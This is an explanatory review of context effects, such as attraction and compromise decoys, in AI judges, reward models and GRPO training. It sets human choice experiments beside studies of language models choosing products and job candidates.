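# Context effects in AI preference judgments: errors or legitimate sensitivity to alternatives

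## Choice sets, AI judges and the three context effects

A context effect occurs when the preference between two options changes because of which other options are present. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied these effects in people since the 1970s. Whether language models show them too now matters, because people often use these models to judge which of several answers, job candidates or products is best.

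Suppose a company uses a language model to grade draft replies to its customers. A customer asks how to reset a router. Reply A gives every step correctly, but in one dense paragraph. Reply B is easy to follow but leaves out a step. When the model compares these two, it picks A. The company then adds a third reply, a version of B that leaves out another step and slightly muddles the rest. When the model compares all three, it picks B. The text of A and B is unchanged. The difference is the *choice set*, or menu, which is the set of options shown together when the model makes its judgment.

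This change of verdict may be a mistake, or it may be sensible if the third reply gives information about what a good reply looks like here. The difference matters because developers use such verdicts to train and rank other AI systems.

### What AI judges and reward models do

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or rank options. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders can copy a judge's abilities, describes the usual prompt as containing a user's question, one or more candidate answers, the judging criteria and sometimes a reference answer. Developers use AI judges to evaluate other models' open-ended output, where human graders would cost too much, and in filters for harmful content.

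A *reward model* also evaluates answers. It learns from preference data, which records which of two answers someone preferred, and it gives each answer a single number. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Unlike a prompted judge, which takes its criteria from the prompt, a reward model gets its criteria from its training data, and it usually doesn't explain its scores.

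Judging takes three forms. In *pointwise* judging, the judge sees one answer and scores it, say 7 out of 10. In *pairwise* judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one, though sometimes it can declare a tie. In *listwise* judging, it ranks several answers shown together. The company in the router example moved from pairwise to listwise judging when it added the third reply. A reward model scores pointwise, but sorting its scores gives a ranking.

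The standard link between scores and pairwise preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each option has a score *s*, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

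Reward models commonly learn with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the training objective that Sun and colleagues give, the penalty for each recorded preference is the negative logarithm of its Bradley–Terry probability, which is the logistic function of the score difference. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if one point below. Training lowers the average penalty, and so finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The formula has no term for a third option.

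### Where the third option must lie

Psychologists usually describe context effects with a diagram that has one attribute on each axis. Suppose a careful human grader has scored the router replies for accuracy and clarity, each from 0 to 100. Reply A gets 80 for accuracy and 40 for clarity, and reply B gets 60 for both. If accuracy is on the horizontal axis and clarity is on the vertical axis, A lies below and to the right of B. Neither *dominates* the other, since each is better on one attribute.

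Let B be the *target*, the option that adding a third option should help. A is the *competitor*, and the added option is the *decoy*. The three classic effects differ in the decoy's position.

| Effect | Decoy's accuracy | Decoy's clarity | Where the decoy lies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 55 | 55 | Below B on both attributes, but clearer than A | B gains on A, because B plainly beats the decoy |
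| Compromise | 40 | 80 | Beyond B, on the side away from A | B gains on A, because B is now the middle option |
| Similarity | 82 | 38 | Next to A, and about as good | B gains on A, because the decoy takes support from A |

The attraction effect has the strictest requirement. The decoy must be worse than B on both attributes but not worse than A on both, so its accuracy must be below 60 and its clarity between 40 and 60. If its clarity fell below 40, A would dominate it too, and the decoy would no longer single out B. Experimenters often relax this requirement by letting the decoy tie with the target on one attribute. A decoy with an accuracy of 75 and a clarity of 35 would make A the target instead.

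In the similarity effect, the target is the option that the decoy does *not* resemble. Trueblood, Liu and colleagues follow this convention in their version of the diagram in *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*. The similarity effect can work against the compromise effect. A decoy that scores 58 for accuracy and 62 for clarity would put B in the middle, which should help B, but it would also closely resemble B and take support from it. The decoy's distance from its neighbour therefore matters as much as its direction.

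Real answers differ in far more than two ways, and a judge has to infer their qualities from the text. The diagram fits a product listing with a price and a rating much better than it fits two essays.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and regularity

One of the two rules that context effects violate is *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which requires that the preference between two options not depend on which others are present. For a judge that gives firm verdicts, *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) defines the violation as occurring when two choice sets both contain *a* and *b*, but the judge chooses *a* and not *b* from one set, and *b* and not *a* from the other. In the paper's example, each item has a basic score plus a bonus that depends on the other items present. Item *a* beats *b* by 1.1 to 0.8 when *c* is present, but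 loses by 0.7 to 0.9 when *d* is present instead. A system that scores every item alone has no such bonuses, so its choices cannot depend on context in this sense.

Many judges and all human populations give varying answers, so a probabilistic version of IIA is more useful. It requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to stay the same whatever other options are present. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built this requirement into a model of choice in 1959. In his model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to larger menus, an option's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the available options' scores. Adding an option enlarges that sum and so reduces every existing option's probability by the same proportion.

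*Regularity* is weaker than IIA. It requires only that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Any choice pattern that obeys IIA also obeys regularity, because IIA makes the existing options lose share in the same proportion, so none of them can gain. But a pattern can obey regularity and still violate IIA, as some invented figures for the router replies show.

| Choice set | A | B | Added option | Ratio of A to B | Rule broken |
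|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – | 1.50 | – |
| With an addition, under Luce's model | 54% | 36% | 10% | 1.50 | None |
| With an attraction decoy that few choose | 50% | 48% | 2% | 1.04 | IIA and regularity |
| With an attraction decoy that more choose | 51% | 39% | 10% | 1.31 | IIA only |
| With a near-copy of A | 32% | 38% | 30% | 0.84 | IIA only |

In the third row, B's share rises from 40% to 48% even though the menu has grown, which violates regularity. In the last row, B overtakes A only because A loses support to its near-copy. No option's share rises, so regularity holds. The attraction effect can therefore violate both regularity and IIA, whereas the similarity effect violates only IIA. B also gains on A in the fourth row, but the decoy takes a share of its own, so anyone who interprets an experiment only by whether B's share rose would miss the gain.

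### The discovery in people, and the dispute over it

Luce remarked in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not disconfirmed. Huber, Payne and Puto disconfirmed it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 business students to choose among options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option was described by two numbers. In one problem the target was a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and the competitor cost $2.60 with a rating of 70. One version of the decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40.

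In 18 of 24 comparisons the target's share was higher with a decoy than without one, and the average gain was 9.2 points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The students almost never chose the decoy itself. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weak attribute, like the beer rated 40, added about 13 points, while decoys that filled in the range of its strong attribute added about 4. Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys, and the effect was much smaller. The target's share was 53%, against 56% with the decoy. They attributed the smaller effect to the students' tendency to repeat their earlier answers.

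In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) predicted the compromise effect, reasoning that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best justify, and that a middle option is easy to defend. In a study of 372 marketing students, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points larger when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. In the cleanest test, the list included batteries marked as unavailable, which could not take choices from the others. A battery with a 12-hour life and a 2% risk of corrosion got 66% of choices when the unavailable battery put it in the middle, and 40% when it did not. Simonson also reproduced the attraction effect. A $1.90 beer got 31% of choices in a two-beer menu, 43% when the menu also had a decoy that it dominated, and 19% when the decoy favoured the other beer.

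Dozens of similar demonstrations followed, but two papers seriously challenged the effect in 2014. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with options that people could see or taste, or that differed in other ways not expressed in numbers. They found no attraction effect in any of them. In one, adding a watered-down grape drink to a choice between grape and cherry reduced the normal grape drink's share from 53% to 39%, the opposite of the expected result. They then kept the options the same and varied only how they presented them. When people read a gamble's odds as percentages, a decoy doubled the target's share from 14% to 28%. When people saw the odds as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts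 to produce the effect. Only 11 gave reliable results, significantly fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power.

The main reply has been that the effect exists but depends on the design of the experiment. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) reports the effect with photographs. Participants chose between a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Adding a large bottle that was only partly full raised the full large bottle's share of choices from 42.5% to 69.9%. However, the effect reversed when the pictures differed in qualities such as colour, which people do not perceive as larger or smaller amounts. This suggests that the earlier failures depended less on the use of pictures than on whether people could see at a glance that the decoy was worse.

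Layout may also matter. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, a review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, describes a series of studies that found attraction and compromise effects when each option had its own row in a table. When the same figures were arranged with each option in its own column, the attraction effect was weak or absent and the compromise effect reversed. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that attention explains this. In their simulations, all three effects appear if people spend more time comparing similar options, and the attraction and compromise effects reverse if they spend more time comparing dissimilar ones.

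The largest direct test supports only part of this. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their methods in advance and recruited 2,293 people, most of whom chose among three consumer goods under one of two table layouts. They found a robust attraction effect, whose strength varied with the order of the options and with whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not with whether the table used rows or columns. They measured the target's share of all choices that went to either the target or the competitor, so 50% means no effect. A share above 50% shows a breach of IIA, but it cannot by itself show a breach of regularity, which requires a comparison with the two-option menu.

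On this evidence, the attraction effect in people is real but most reliable when a few explicit numbers make it obvious that the decoy is worse. Researchers have since tested AI judges in similar ways, and those findings also call for caution, because a result from a table of prices and ratings may not carry over to a comparison of long written answers.

### Changes of verdict that are not context effects

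An *order effect* is a change of verdict when the same options appear in a different order. A judge that picks whichever of A and B comes first shows an order effect rather than a context effect, because the choice set stays the same. Sun and colleagues note that prompted judges may be sensitive to the order of the answers, the wording of the prompt and the randomness in a language model's text generation. Order and context effects are easy to confuse, because adding a third option may change the positions of the other two. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of an experiment in which people looked for the largest of three rectangles. Across all six left-to-right orders together, the attraction effect was small. But three of the orders gave a strong attraction effect and two gave a strong effect in the opposite direction, so an experiment that used only one order could have found either.

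In a *wording effect*, the instruction changes while the options and their order stay the same. Suppose a judge names A when asked which of two replies is better, and also when asked which is worse. The two answers conflict, but no other option has influenced them. A judge may also vary at random, giving different verdicts on an identical prompt, so experimenters have to repeat each prompt and compare the frequencies of the verdicts.

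*Intransitivity* concerns several pairs taken together. Preferences are *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. Suppose a judge prefers whichever reply wins on at least two of three criteria, and the replies have these marks:

| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These preferences form a *cycle*. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce it, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. But the judge has seen each pair only on its own, so there is no context effect yet.

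A cycle does lead to a violation of IIA if the judge must pick a single winner from all three replies. Whichever reply it picks, it passes over another that it preferred when it compared just those two. A judge can also have a context effect without a cycle. In the router example, it could prefer A to B and both to the muddled copy, which is transitive, and still pick B when it sees all three.

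## Which AI judges can respond to the other options

A third answer can change a judge's verdict on A and B only if the judge reads it alongside them. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) defines two basic judge designs. A scoring function *r(x, y)* takes an instruction *x* and one answer *y*, and returns a number. A ranking function takes the instruction and all the answers, and returns an order, so only this design can take the third answer into account when comparing A and B.

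### Scoring one answer at a time

If a reward model scores each answer alone, the scores *r(x, A)* and *r(x, B)* depend only on the instruction *x* and each answer's text, so they are the same in every menu that contains A and B. The difference *r(x, A) − r(x, B)* is therefore the same too, and so is everything that depends only on it, including which answer ranks higher and the Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred to B. Under Luce's model, the ratio of the two choice probabilities is the exponential of this difference, so it also stays fixed. A reward model of this kind obeys IIA however good or bad its scores are.

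The proof assumes that the model's input contains only the instruction and one answer. This assumption fails when a developer has a language model score several answers in one conversation, because the earlier answers stay in the input.

The proof also assumes that an answer always gets the same score. A prompted judge may give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. The chance that A outscores B still doesn't depend on the menu, but how often each comes first can. Suppose A always scores 7, while B scores 9 or 5 with equal probability, so each wins half the time. If a new answer always scores 8, B still comes first half the time, but A never does. The ratio of A's first places to B's falls from 1 to 0, although A and B are scored as before. Regularity still holds, because adding an answer can't raise another answer's chance of coming first. An experimenter who counts only first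 places could therefore mistake random variation in scores for sensitivity to the menu.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "listwise" reward models that learn from full rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to rankings. Despite their name, these models use the list only in training. They score each answer alone when in use, so the proof also applies to them.

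### How a reward model inherits a context effect

The proof concerns how a reward model works in use, not what it has learned. Its training labels may come from people who saw several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt together. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe several such procedures, including one in which people picked from batches of four. Developers often split each ranking into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, so a ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. A single pair does not record the other answers the labeller saw, even though Lambert and colleagues warn that the number of options may affect people's preferences.

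Suppose labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time when they see only those two, but 45% of the time when the group also contains D, a muddled copy of B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.41 for A, and 45% to a lead of 0.20 for B. A reward model trained on labels from the larger groups will then score B above A in every group, even those without D. If half the labels came from each setting, A would lead by 0.10. The labellers' context effect becomes a constant bias in the scores, and changing the group cannot reveal it because the reward model's scores don't depend on the group.

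How much bias remains depends on which answers tend to appear in the same group. If muddled copies of A are as common as muddled copies of B, the two distortions should largely cancel. They won't cancel if the model that wrote the answers tends to make one kind of mistake more than the other. For example, if it often leaves out steps when trying to write simple replies, labellers would keep seeing good simple replies next to worse ones, and the reward model could learn to overvalue simplicity. This prediction is based on the mechanism rather than on measurements.

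Benchmarks can rest on the same assumption. For *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people rank eight models' answers to questions about images. The researchers then made a smaller test by drawing four of the eight answers at random and keeping their relative order. That order is correct for the smaller set only if people would have ranked the four answers the same way without seeing the others, which is what IIA requires.

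### Comparing two answers at a time

A pairwise judge reads only answers A and B, so a third answer cannot affect its verdict. But the weight it gives each criterion can change from pair to pair. For example, a judge might pick the more accurate answer if the two differ by at least 10 points in accuracy, and otherwise pick the clearer one.

| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 |
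| Q | 74 | 50 |
| R | 68 | 60 |

Q beats P and R beats Q, because in both cases the accuracy gap is only six points and the clearer reply wins. But P beats R, because their gap is 12 points and the more accurate reply wins. The result is a cycle that, like the earlier one, no set of fixed scores can reproduce. Cycles can also appear when developers pool the verdicts of several judges. Yang and colleagues attribute the cycles in their data on video questions to disagreement between annotators.

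A third answer does matter once a developer turns pairwise verdicts into scores. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer's reward can be the average of its pairwise scores against the rest of its group. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar average. A language model scores both answers in every pair, once in each order.

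Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and also beats D in 60%, while B beats D, its own muddled copy, in 95%.

| Group | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | D's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | – |
| A, B and D | 60% | 67.5% | 22.5% |

B now leads because its easy wins over D count as much as its losses to A. The judge's verdict on A and B hasn't changed, yet the whole procedure shows an attraction effect. This reversal could not occur if the win rates fitted the Bradley–Terry model, because the answer with the higher score would have the better chance against every third answer. These win rates don't fit the model because, if A beats B and D equally often, it implies that B and D are evenly matched, but B beats D easily.

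The choice of opponents matters even more when the judge makes only some of the comparisons. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for AI-generated images, notes that comparing every pair among *G* answers takes *G(G − 1)/2* comparisons, and that schemes that make fewer comparisons make the rewards depend on which opponents are chosen. One such scheme, which Aggarwal and colleagues call pivot comparison, picks one answer at random and compares all the others with it. In the example above, the random choice of pivot decides the winner. If D is the pivot, B gets 95% and A gets 60%, but if A is the pivot, A gets 60% and B gets 40%.

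Some developers train a judge on pairs but have it score answers one at a time, partly because this takes less computation. Eight answers need only eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* recommends this combination of training and scoring, and *IRPM* (2026) uses it for a reward model that gives its verdicts as text. The invariance proof applies again when such a judge is used, because it scores each answer alone.

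### Reading all the answers together

Only a listwise judge can change how it compares A and B within a single judgment because of a third answer. A judge must see the items together to apply the bonuses in Pfannschmidt and colleagues' example, which depend on the other items present. Recent reward models take in several answers together in two main ways.

The first way is to have a language model read everything before writing its verdict. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that reads a question, a group of answers and a written principle, such as a preference for clear, concise language. The model writes its reasoning, then scores each answer and ranks them. Because it reads all the answers before scoring any, every answer can influence every score. Aggarwal and colleagues' judge can also work this way, and they tried it on groups of three.

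Yang and colleagues use the second way, which involves no written verdict. Their model joins the answers into one sequence, takes its internal state at the end of each answer, and converts each state into a score with a small additional network. The model processes text from left to right, so a score can reflect only the answer itself and the answers before it. The decoy D can therefore change the score of A or B only if it comes before that answer. In the order A, D, B, it can change only B's score. An experimenter who always put the decoy last would find no context effect, however strongly the model responded to decoys in other positions. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training so that the model doesn't learn to favour particular positions, but an early answer's score still cannot reflect a later answer.

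Their training objective uses Luce's formula, but this doesn't guarantee IIA. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the best answer's probability under that formula. Luce's model gives each option a fixed score, but here the scores can depend on the group, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities can change.

Developers accept this dependence partly because joint scoring has often given more accurate verdicts. But a judge that can respond to other answers may not do so often. Sun and colleagues tested several capable judges and found average agreement of about 89% between pointwise scores and either of the other two formats, and 95% between pairwise and listwise verdicts. The 5% disagreement between pairwise and listwise verdicts includes order effects and random variation, so third answers probably account for only part of it. The comparison did not use decoys designed to change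 the verdict, so it provides little evidence of how the judges would respond to them.

### Attraction from adding up ranks

A judge can show an attraction effect without misjudging any answer on any criterion. For example, it might rank the answers on each of two criteria, give zero points for last place and one more point for each place above it, and then add up the points.

| Menu | Order on criterion 1 | Order on criterion 2 | A's points | B's points | D's points |
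|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | B, A | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | – |
| A, B and D | A, B, D | B, D, A | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A and B tie without D, but B wins 3 to 2 when D is added. D is an attraction decoy because it is worse than B on both criteria but better than A on criterion 2. Its place between B and A on criterion 2 widens B's lead there from one point to two. A's lead on criterion 1 stays at one point because D ranks last.

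The same thing happens with any number of criteria and any positive weights. A new answer changes the gap between A's and B's ranks on a criterion only if it falls between them. An attraction decoy is worse than B on every criterion but better than A on at least one. It therefore falls between them on at least one criterion, and only where B is ahead, so adding it always helps B against A. A judge that added up the original marks instead of ranks would avoid the effect, because A's and B's totals would not depend on the decoy.

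Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, prove a related result for choice probabilities. Under their Additive Attention Rule, an option earns rank points on each attribute, with one point for last place. To get the option's choice probability, the rule multiplies these points by the attention each attribute receives, averages them across attributes, and divides by the total rank points available on one attribute in the menu. Any remaining probability is the chance of choosing nothing.

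If criterion 1 has a weight of 0.5 and criterion 2 a weight of 0.4, A leads B by 23.3% to 21.7% when only A and B are present. When D is added, B leads A by 18.3% to 15.8%. This reversal occurs whenever criterion 1 has more weight than criterion 2 but less than twice as much. It violates IIA but not regularity, because adding D lowers both A's and B's shares.

The rule cannot produce a compromise effect, which Basu Mallik and colleagues define as the middle option becoming the most popular. Suppose the new option is now an extreme one, E, and the options rank A, B, E on criterion 1 and E, B, A on criterion 2, so B is the middle option. B beats A only if criterion 2 has more weight than criterion 1, and it beats E only if criterion 1 has more weight, so no pair of weights lets B beat both.

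This definition requires more than a gain on the competitor. With the same weights, adding E reduces the ratio of A's share to B's from 1.08 to 1.06, so B gains slightly but never overtakes A. Basu Mallik and colleagues note that a compromise effect would need a different scale for the ranks, such as a concave one, where second place is worth more than the midpoint of first and last. If the three places were worth 2, 1.5 and 0 points, B would get 3 points with equal weights, and A and E would get 2 each. A judge that strongly favours middle options must therefore be doing something other than adding up evenly spaced ranks.

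### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Even when a judge scores each answer without seeing the others, training can depend on how the scores compare. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, generates several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. In the version in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), an answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

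| Answer | Score | Advantage in a group of two | Advantage in a group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | +1 | +1.02 |
| Second | 0.6 | −1 | +0.34 |
| Third | 0.1 | – | −1.36 |

In the group of two, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The third answer lowers the mean to 0.5 and raises the standard deviation to 0.29. The first two answers keep the same scores and order, but training now encourages the second answer instead of discouraging it. The reward model has no context effect here, because the change comes entirely from how GRPO processes its scores.

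A very high score has the opposite effect. If the third answer scored 3, the other two would fall below the mean. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that a single extreme score from an overconfident reward model can shrink the other answers' advantages towards zero or give them the wrong sign, even when the ranking is right. In a group of two, any difference in scores, however small, gives advantages of +1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO then uses only the pairwise preference.

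These changes of sign need not bias training as a whole. When a reward depends only on the answer, the other answers' scores are independent of it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that subtracting the mean of those scores therefore changes individual updates but not the expected update. GRPO's mean also includes the answer's own score, but *Le Critique* (2026) shows that this only multiplies every advantage by a constant. Both results apply to the version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In that version, training encourages a mediocre answer when its group is unusually weak and discourages it when the group is unusually strong, but these effects average out over many groups.

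Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *CoRPO* that GRPO can still encourage a wrong answer simply because the rest of the group is worse. Larger groups would not fully solve this, since a wrong answer can also score above the model's true average. They instead compare each score with the group's mean or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0.7, the answer that scores 0.6 would be 0.1 below the baseline in both groups in the table. A fixed threshold makes sense for mathematics or code, where an answer is right or wrong, but it is harder to apply to open-ended writing, which has no obvious cutoff.

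The expected update does change when the reward depends on the group, as with average win rates or a listwise judge. Gao and colleagues prove that if such a reward treats the other answers symmetrically, the expected update has two parts. One part favours answers with a high expected reward. The other is an answer's effect on the total reward of the rest of the group, multiplied by −1/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the group's size. An update designed to raise the group's average reward would multiply this effect by +1. GRPO therefore favours answers that lower the others' rewards, and Gao and colleagues compare it to a zero-sum tournament.

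This does little harm to average win rates. Each win for one answer is a loss for another, so the group's average is always 50%, and an answer can raise its own win rate only by lowering the others'. In a group of *K* answers, GRPO strengthens this part of the reward by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 2 for two answers and 1.14 for eight. The direction of training changes only if the developer combines win rates with some other reward.

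GRPO weakens rewards for variety much more, because two answers that differ from each other both get the bonus. In a group of two, the bonuses cancel completely. GRPO keeps a third of the intended weight in a group of four and three-sevenths in a group of eight. Gao and colleagues tested a related case, in which they rewarded a model for matching the spread of people's opinions on survey questions. With GRPO and two answers per question, the model converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When they instead credited each answer with its contribution to the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

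A listwise judge with an attraction effect could create a similar problem. If D makes B look better, B's reward rises, which counts against D under GRPO. An answer that makes the others look worse gets credit for it, even if it is no better itself. Gao and colleagues' training experiments used rewards for variety and for matching human opinion, so they don't show how strong this incentive would be with a listwise judge.

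## Evidence of attraction and compromise effects in language models

Some language models show an attraction effect when they choose between products or job candidates that are each described by two numbers. There is less evidence for a compromise effect, and some of it is contradictory. It is still unknown whether AI judges show either effect when they compare written answers, because there appears to be no experiment in which a judge chooses from a set of answers that includes an attraction or compromise decoy.

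The most detailed decoy experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that developers have since replaced. These experiments are now mainly useful for their designs and for showing how a decoy score can mislead.

### Products with a price and a quality rating

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the 1982 experiment by Huber and colleagues. Language models had to choose a frying pan, a phone, a car or a property based on its price and a quality rating. The control questions offered two options, and the others added a decoy that was 25% or 50% more expensive than the target, rated 10 to 20 points lower, or both. With four wordings per product and every order of the options, there were 432 control questions and 5,184 questions with a decoy.

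Their bias score is the target's share of choices with the decoy present minus its share with the decoy absent. Because the menu without the decoy has only two options, a positive score violates regularity as well as IIA. They computed separate scores for menus where the target was the expensive option and where it was the cheap one.

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the effect comes from *instruction tuning*, which further trains a model to follow instructions, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compared models before and after such training.

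| Model | Expensive target, before | Expensive target, after | Cheap target, before | Cheap target, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci, then DaVinci-003) | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| T5 (then Flan-T5) | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (then Mistral-Instruct) | 0.03 | 0.24 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.38 | – | 0.05 |

They conclude that the extra training creates or amplifies the bias, but the scores support this only in part. No tuned model has a clearly positive score for both expensive and cheap targets. GPT-4 shows the largest effect, 38 percentage points, when the target is expensive, but its 5-point effect when the target is cheap is not statistically significant.

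Some of the negative scores mostly reflect the order of the options rather than the effect of decoys. DaVinci, the original GPT-3, chose the last option almost every time. A model that does this picks the target in half of the two-option menus and a third of the three-option menus, so its score is −0.17 whatever the options are. DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17. Its tuned successor's scores are close to zero, but this change may mean only that the newer model's choices depend on the figures, as they must before a decoy can influence them.

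Flan-T5's score of −0.18 has a different cause. It chose the expensive option in almost every control question, so adding a decoy could hardly raise that share. The share fell instead, because Flan-T5 sometimes chose a decoy that cost even more. People in the original experiments almost never chose the decoy. A model that does so apparently does not identify the decoy as worse than the target, and that comparison is supposed to make the target attractive.

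Other results fit the human pattern better. When DaVinci-003 chose between properties, a decoy raised its preference for the cheap target more as the price gap between target and competitor grew. Showing the models a few unrelated choices first, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, changed the scores of most tuned models only slightly, although Mistral-Instruct's decoy scores fell steadily as the number of examples rose.

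All these questions asked which product the model would choose, without describing a buyer or a budget. An AI judge normally has criteria to apply, so a bias in open-ended shopping questions might shrink when the prompt includes criteria.

### Job candidates

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, did state the criteria. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and to fill one of six jobs: full-stack developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist, house cleaner or nurse. Each job required two qualifications, which the prompt called equally important. For the nurse, the candidates had this experience:

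| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The target and the competitor mirror each other, so a recruiter who follows the instructions has no reason to favour either. The decoy has one year less than the target on each qualification, but two more years of patient care than the competitor.

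GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both strongly favoured options in particular positions or with particular letters, so Valkanova and Yordanov ran every menu in all six orders and averaged the results. They could read the probability of each letter directly for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so for GPT-4 they collected 100 replies for each order, or 600 for each menu.

Adding the decoy raised the target's probability above its level in the two-candidate menu for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for all but mechanical engineer with GPT-4. The average effect was larger for GPT-4. These violations of regularity are the clearest demonstration so far of an attraction effect in a language model, and a preference for certain positions is unlikely to explain them because the results are averaged over all the orders.

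The design also makes the effect easy to see, because when two candidates are nearly tied, a small change in preference alters many choices. A decoy that adds 0.4 to the target's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing it over the competitor) moves a 50% share to 60%, but a 95% share only to 97%. The experiment therefore provides evidence mainly about close decisions, and little evidence about how often a decoy would overturn a clear one.

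#### Moving the decoy around

Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the third candidate every combination of qualifications, from one to eight years of experience or from a certificate to a postdoctoral position, and mapped the change in the target's probability. When only one of the other two candidates dominated the third, the third helped that candidate. When the third was worse than both, it had little influence.

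The maps also show why the effect was missing for the mechanical engineer, one of two jobs that combined an academic degree with years of experience. For this job, GPT-4 did respond to a decoy if it had the same degree as the target. But for jobs with two numerical qualifications, the effect was strongest when the target was better than the decoy on both. The target also sometimes gained, though less consistently, when the third candidate was better but could not be hired because they had no work permit. Psychologists call such an unavailable option a *phantom decoy*.

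GPT-4's maps contain the best evidence of a compromise effect in a language model. The target had three years of the first qualification and six of the second, while the competitor had six and three. When the third candidate had one and eight, the target became the middle option and its probability rose. A fixed preference for balanced candidates cannot explain this, because the target and competitor are equally balanced. GPT-3.5 showed much weaker signs of the effect.

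Valkanova and Yordanov also point out that the target lost a good deal of support when the third candidate was the most balanced. This is weaker evidence of a compromise effect, since any strong third candidate takes choices from the others, and a fixed preference for balance would be enough to explain the loss. They describe the compromise results as strong indications and report no separate statistical test of them.

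#### Pronouns, warnings and second CVs

In another experiment, the target and the competitor had opposite genders, which the prompt indicated only through "his" and "her". With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target significantly more when it had the same pronoun as the target. The pronoun is irrelevant to the candidates' qualifications, but sharing one may make two candidates look more alike and so easier to compare. In two of the jobs, a male decoy reduced a female target's chances. GPT-4 showed no difference on average, although results varied by job.

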